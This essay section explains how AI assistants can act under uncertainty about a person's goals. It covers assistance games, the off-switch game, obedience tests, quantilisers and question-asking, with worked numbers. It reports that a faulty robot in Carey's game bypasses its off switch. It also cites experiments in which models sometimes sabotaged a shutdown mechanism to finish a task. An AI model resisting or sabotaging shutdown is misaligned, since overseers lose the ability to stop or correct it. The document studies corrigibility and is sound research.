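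The same principle covers preferences the model remembers. In an example reported in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a user who has previously said she values predictable hours wants help comparing job offers. The model may use this preference as long as it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the revised document.

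As thezvi observes, OpenAI's document consists mainly of rules for action, while Anthropic's puts more weight on character. This difference matters when an assistant has a flawed model of people, because the assistant has to use that model to judge what a person would endorse on reflection. A rule to raise the issue and let the person decide depends little on how good the model is, but it offers less to people who want someone to hold them to a plan.

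In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model should ask her one question and place the order if she confirms. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask, because her rule was about impulse purchases.

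Suppose the cake gives her 1 of benefit now and does her 1.5 of harm later, and her b is 0.5. From a distance she doesn't want it, which is why she made the rule. In the moment it feels worth 1 − (0.5 × 1.5) = 0.25, and a question that takes two seconds to answer won't change that. The question helps someone who ordered without thinking or forgot her rule, but someone with strong present bias will confirm the order and eat the cake.

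Thezvi argues that users should be able to bind themselves more tightly, with rules that take considerable effort to undo. OpenAI's approach follows from its principle that a person's later instructions override their earlier ones. This protects a user whose circumstances have changed, and it prevents an assistant from using an old instruction to refuse a reasonable request. But it also means she can't get the help she asked for when she was thinking clearly. A rule she could change at any time, with the change taking effect the next day, would better help her keep to her earlier decision while still letting her adapt to new circumstances.

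## How should an assistant act when its model of the person may be wrong?

An assistant usually has to act before anyone can tell whether its model of the person is right. It can follow its best guess, ask the person or do nothing, but it has to judge which of these is best using the same model, which may be wrong.

Researchers often study this problem as an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot share one payoff, set by the person's reward function. Only she knows that function, so the robot has to learn about it from what she does.

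### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a robot's decision about a single action. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or tell the person its plan and let her allow or stop it. If she never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision is never worse than the other two options, because she'll allow the action only if it's good for her.

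Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring to her is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

so the robot should defer if e is below 0.4. With equal stakes like these, a robot that favours acting should defer whenever the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time.

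Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a model where the possible values follow a bell curve and the person errs less often when more is at stake. The robot's uncertainty about her goals gives it a reason to defer to her, and her mistakes weaken that reason. Deferring less is sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

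But the robot's estimate of e, the person's error rate, comes from its model of how she decides. Suppose she errs 10% of the time and the robot thinks she errs 50% of the time. It expects 0.1 from deferring and 0.2 from acting alone, so it acts alone. Deferring would have been worth 0.5, so the robot loses 0.3 by underestimating her. If she instead errs 50% of the time and the robot thinks she errs 10% of the time, it defers and gets 0.1 instead of 0.2, which is a smaller loss here.

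### When a robot can't be corrected

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an AI system that is uncertain about people's preferences might still not defer to them. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain of learning their actual preferences. The second is a problem for any assistant whose model of how people choose may be wrong, because the assistant can learn what a person wants from her decision only if it interprets that decision correctly.

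*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe action is worth 1. She knows which case she's in and tells the robot what to do. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it scores the risky action at 54 when it's worth −50. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she says. As a result, she loses 50 in one game out of 20, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the other games can make up.

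Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action, stop any robot that ignores her and gain 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will bypass the switch if it can. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. These games have an error in the reward function, not the decision model, but Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar failures.

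*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at other tasks could outweigh them. Whether the robot stopped would then not depend on its opinion of the person's judgement. The paper cites experiments in which models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

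A robot can also be impossible to correct even when its programming has no errors. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are stacked, and the person places the third, then the robot places the fourth. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

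Suppose the robot assumes she acts as if she were working alone. It expects her to place her block at the side if she wants A, and to pick either position with equal probability if she wants B. If it starts out 75% sure she wants B and she places her block at the side, its belief in A rises only from 25% to 40%, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If she places her block on top instead, it puts the last one at the side, which also completes B. She can't get A whatever she does, and the same is true whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B.

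The proposed solution is for the robot to treat her move as a signal. Someone who wants B can avoid confusion by placing her block on top, so a block at the side must mean that she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one move is enough to identify the goal if each goal has its own signal, signalling has no downside for the person, and the person is almost perfectly rational.

This seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan's advice, described earlier, that robots should assume people aren't trying to teach. If a person wants B but doesn't know the signals, she'll place her block at the side half the time and get A. When 75% of people want B and nobody knows the signals, the robot that looks for signals builds the right shape 62.5% of the time, while the robot that always ends up building B is right 75% of the time. But only the first robot lets people who learn the signals get either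 shape. So a robot that people can correct may be less accurate until they learn how to correct it.

### Obeying when the model doesn't fit

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what an assistant gives up by always obeying, which seems to be a safe default when its model of the person is doubtful. In the paper's setup, a person gives orders and a robot decides whether to follow them. A robot that works out what she wants and occasionally disobeys can do better than one that always obeys, provided its model of her is correct and she sometimes makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants from her orders.

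The advantage over blind obedience can disappear if the assistant's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a travel assistant judges three hotels by a weighted sum of price and distance, and the second hotel is exactly midway between the other two on both. She tells it to book the second because it's quiet. No pair of weights makes that hotel the best of the three, so the assistant will override her. In simulations with ten options at each step, robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed blindly obedient ones. The paper therefore recommends erring towards a model with too many features.

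A wrong beta makes no difference to a robot that acts on whichever reward function best explains the person's orders. A robot that also uses a prior does better when its model is correct, but a wrong beta can mislead it, because beta determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is inadequate. The robot obeys every order for a trial period. For each order, it works out which reward function would best explain that order alone, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action under that reward function. If its model is adequate, the actions should nearly always match. The order for the quiet hotel fails this test. If too many orders fail, the robot obeys every order from then on. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this method improved results when features were missing and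 did not worsen them when no features were missing.

A model of a person can pass the test and still be wrong. Carey describes a robot that treats two different actions as the same. It sees the person repeatedly take the good action, predicts her behaviour perfectly and passes the test, but then takes the bad action every time.

The test is also poor at detecting human bias. A reward function that assigns value to cigarettes can explain every cigarette a reluctant smoker accepts, so an assistant that has mistaken her habit for a goal will find no misfit. Obedience protects people from the assistant's errors but not from their own, so even an assistant that found a misfit and fell back on obedience would fetch the cigarettes she asked for.

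### Acting where several models agree

An assistant can also keep several decision models and act only where they agree. This guards against relying too heavily on one explanation of someone's behaviour. Suppose an assistant has seen Alice put off her paper for several days. One of its models assumes that she plans well and doesn't care about the paper, and another assumes that she cares but procrastinates. The assistant gives the first a 90% probability. Here are some invented payoffs:

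| What the assistant does | If Alice doesn't care | If she procrastinates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the paper | +1 | −3 | +0.6 |
| Reserves her mornings for writing | −2 | +2 | −1.6 |
| Drafts an outline | 0 | +1 | +0.1 |

An assistant that maximises the average will withdraw the paper. One that rejects any action that is harmful under either model will draft an outline. If the 90% is right, the cautious assistant does 0.5 worse on average. But that 90% depends heavily on what the assistant believed about procrastination before it met Alice, and her days off fit both models.

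The rule depends on which models are on the list. If Alice is ill and neither model accounts for illness, an action that looks good under both may still harm her. Adding models makes this less likely but leaves fewer actions that are acceptable under all of them. If the assistant also had to satisfy Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account, in which every reward has the opposite sign, it could never help anyone. Someone has to decide which models are reasonable enough to include, and that requires normative assumptions.

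### Letting people say that they can't compare

Sometimes a person has no single ranking of her options. She might value both money and free time without a fixed idea of how much of one she would give up for the other. If an assistant makes her choose between a well-paid job and one with shorter hours, she may pick the first on Monday and the second on Thursday. An assistant that assumes she has one ranking will conclude that at least one of these choices was a mistake.

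Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot can lose its reason to defer to a person if it wrongly assumes that she has a single ranking of her options. They represent the person by two reward functions. If one option is better on both, she always picks it, but when she must choose between options that are each better on one, she combines the functions with weights that vary from one occasion to the next. She isn't irrational, but she looks error-prone to a robot that expects a single ranking. If the robot is also certain that it knows the ranking, it will never defer to her.

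Their solution is to let her answer that she can't compare the options, and to have the robot learn both reward functions. The robot then treats one option as better than another only if it scores higher on both. They prove that for a person who makes no other mistakes, no alternative is better than deferring. This doesn't show that deferring is best, because the robot may be unable to compare deferring with acting, in which case it does nothing. If she also makes ordinary mistakes, the robot needs to be uncertain about her values as well. In 1,000 simulations with a single reward function, a robot that learned only a best estimate of that function from 30 noisy choices never deferred.

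The argument applies to chatbot training, in which raters usually have to pick one of two answers. Letting them answer "I can't compare these" would keep some real conflicts of value from being mistaken for errors. But raters might also use that option to skip difficult comparisons, so developers would need to find out why they chose it.

### Optimising less

An assistant can also accept that the inferred goal is wrong somewhere and avoid pursuing it too hard. The early-stopping rule described earlier does this by ending optimisation before it starts to do harm. A quantiliser, proposed by Jessica Taylor, instead stays close to ordinary behaviour. It starts with actions that people normally take, ranks them by inferred reward and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%.

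Picking at random from the top 10% of actions limits the damage a rare error can do, because it makes any given action at most ten times as likely as picking from the whole set would. In the earlier example where one video in 100 was harmfully tempting, the top video of 1,000 was worth about −8.5 to Alice. If the assistant picks at random from the top 100, it has about a 10% chance of showing her a tempting video and otherwise shows her a good one. On average she gets about +0.6, compared with −0.1 for a completely random video. The fraction can't be too small, because most of the top 10 videos would be tempting.

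A quantiliser protects people from strange plans by staying near ordinary behaviour, but it helps much less if the error is common, because ordinary behaviour already contains people's biases. Suppose every video has some temptation, and temptation varies twice as much as lasting value. The top video of 1,000 is then worth −4.35 to Alice, and a random one from the top 100 is worth about −2.35. She would be better off with a video picked at random from the whole library, which is worth 0.

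### Asking questions people can answer

Asking may be the best way to resolve doubt about a person's goals, but some questions are too hard to answer well. For example, a programmer may reject a large rewrite of her code because she has no time to check it, even though she would like the result. An assistant that assumes she evaluated the rewrite carefully will conclude that she didn't want it.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this by adding a cost of evaluation to the Boltzmann formula:

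P(she accepts) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (gain − cost × distance²)))

Here distance measures how far the proposal is from what she has now, and cost measures how hard she finds it to check changes. Suppose beta is 1, cost is 0.5 and the gain equals the distance. She'll accept a change of size 1 about 62% of the time, a change of size 2 half the time and a change of size 3 about 18% of the time, even though that last change would be the best of the three for her.

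Refusals can therefore be useful evidence. Her answer reveals almost nothing about how hard she finds checking if the change is tiny, because there is so little to check, or if it is huge, because she'd nearly always refuse it. In this example, her answer is most informative when the change has a size of about 3. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that reveals most about how hard she finds checking is one she'll probably reject. An assistant that only tries to get its suggestions accepted will miss this information.

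Researchers tested an assistant that looks two proposals ahead and considers how each possible answer would change its beliefs. In the first task, it had five proposals to guide a simulated user to the end of her preferred branch of four. Longer jumps were harder for her to evaluate. When evaluation was hard, the assistant succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs. An assistant that learned about the individual user but looked only one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5%, and one that assumed an average difficulty of evaluation succeeded in 20%. When evaluation was easy, looking two proposals ahead did not help.

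The second task allowed only two proposals. The assistant could suggest one of two final goals right away or first suggest a small step whose acceptance or rejection would show which goal the user preferred. The assistant that planned to learn from the user's answer always started with the small step and succeeded 81.5% of the time. One that looked equally far ahead but didn't expect to learn from the answer succeeded 55.5% of the time, and one that looked only one proposal ahead succeeded 55% of the time. So the improvement came from planning to learn, not just from looking further ahead.

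All the users were simulated and followed the response formula exactly. The assistant knew the formula's form and only had to estimate its settings. With real users, it would also need a good measure of distance, since a one-line change to a program can be harder to check than a hundred lines of new comments. A question that someone finds easy can still get a biased answer. Whether the assistant asks about today or tomorrow may matter more than how easy the question is, as the commitment offers in the previous section illustrate.

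### The cost of caution

Questions take time and attention. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if asking causes any loss, a robot with no uncertainty about a person's goals will never defer to her, even if she is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot will defer only if it expects her decision to be worth more than that loss. In the earlier example, deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time gains 0.3, so it's worthwhile only if the loss from interrupting her is smaller than 0.3.

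Too many questions can also make the answers worse. Suppose she has a 10% chance of answering the day's first question wrongly, and each question raises that chance by 2 percentage points for the next one. After 15 questions, the chance is 40%, and asking her is no better than acting alone. An assistant should therefore save its questions for decisions where a mistake would be serious and its models disagree about what to do.

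Making an assistant more uncertain than the evidence justifies can make it safer but less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens a robot's incentive to defer but makes it worse at picking which action to propose. The loss of usefulness is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Finally, doing nothing isn't always harmless. The off-switch game gives it a value of 0, but stopping a car on a motorway or failing to reorder someone's medicine can be worse than an imperfect action. If doing nothing costs 0.5 in the earlier example, deferring is worth

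0.6 × (1 − 1.5e) − 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5e) = 0.4 − 1.1e

and it beats acting alone only if she errs less than about 18% of the time, instead of 40%. Benavoli and colleagues point out that shutting down an aeroplane's autopilot is safe because a qualified pilot is there to take over. Developers can make caution cheaper in the same way, by giving the assistant a safe state to stop in or someone to hand the task to.
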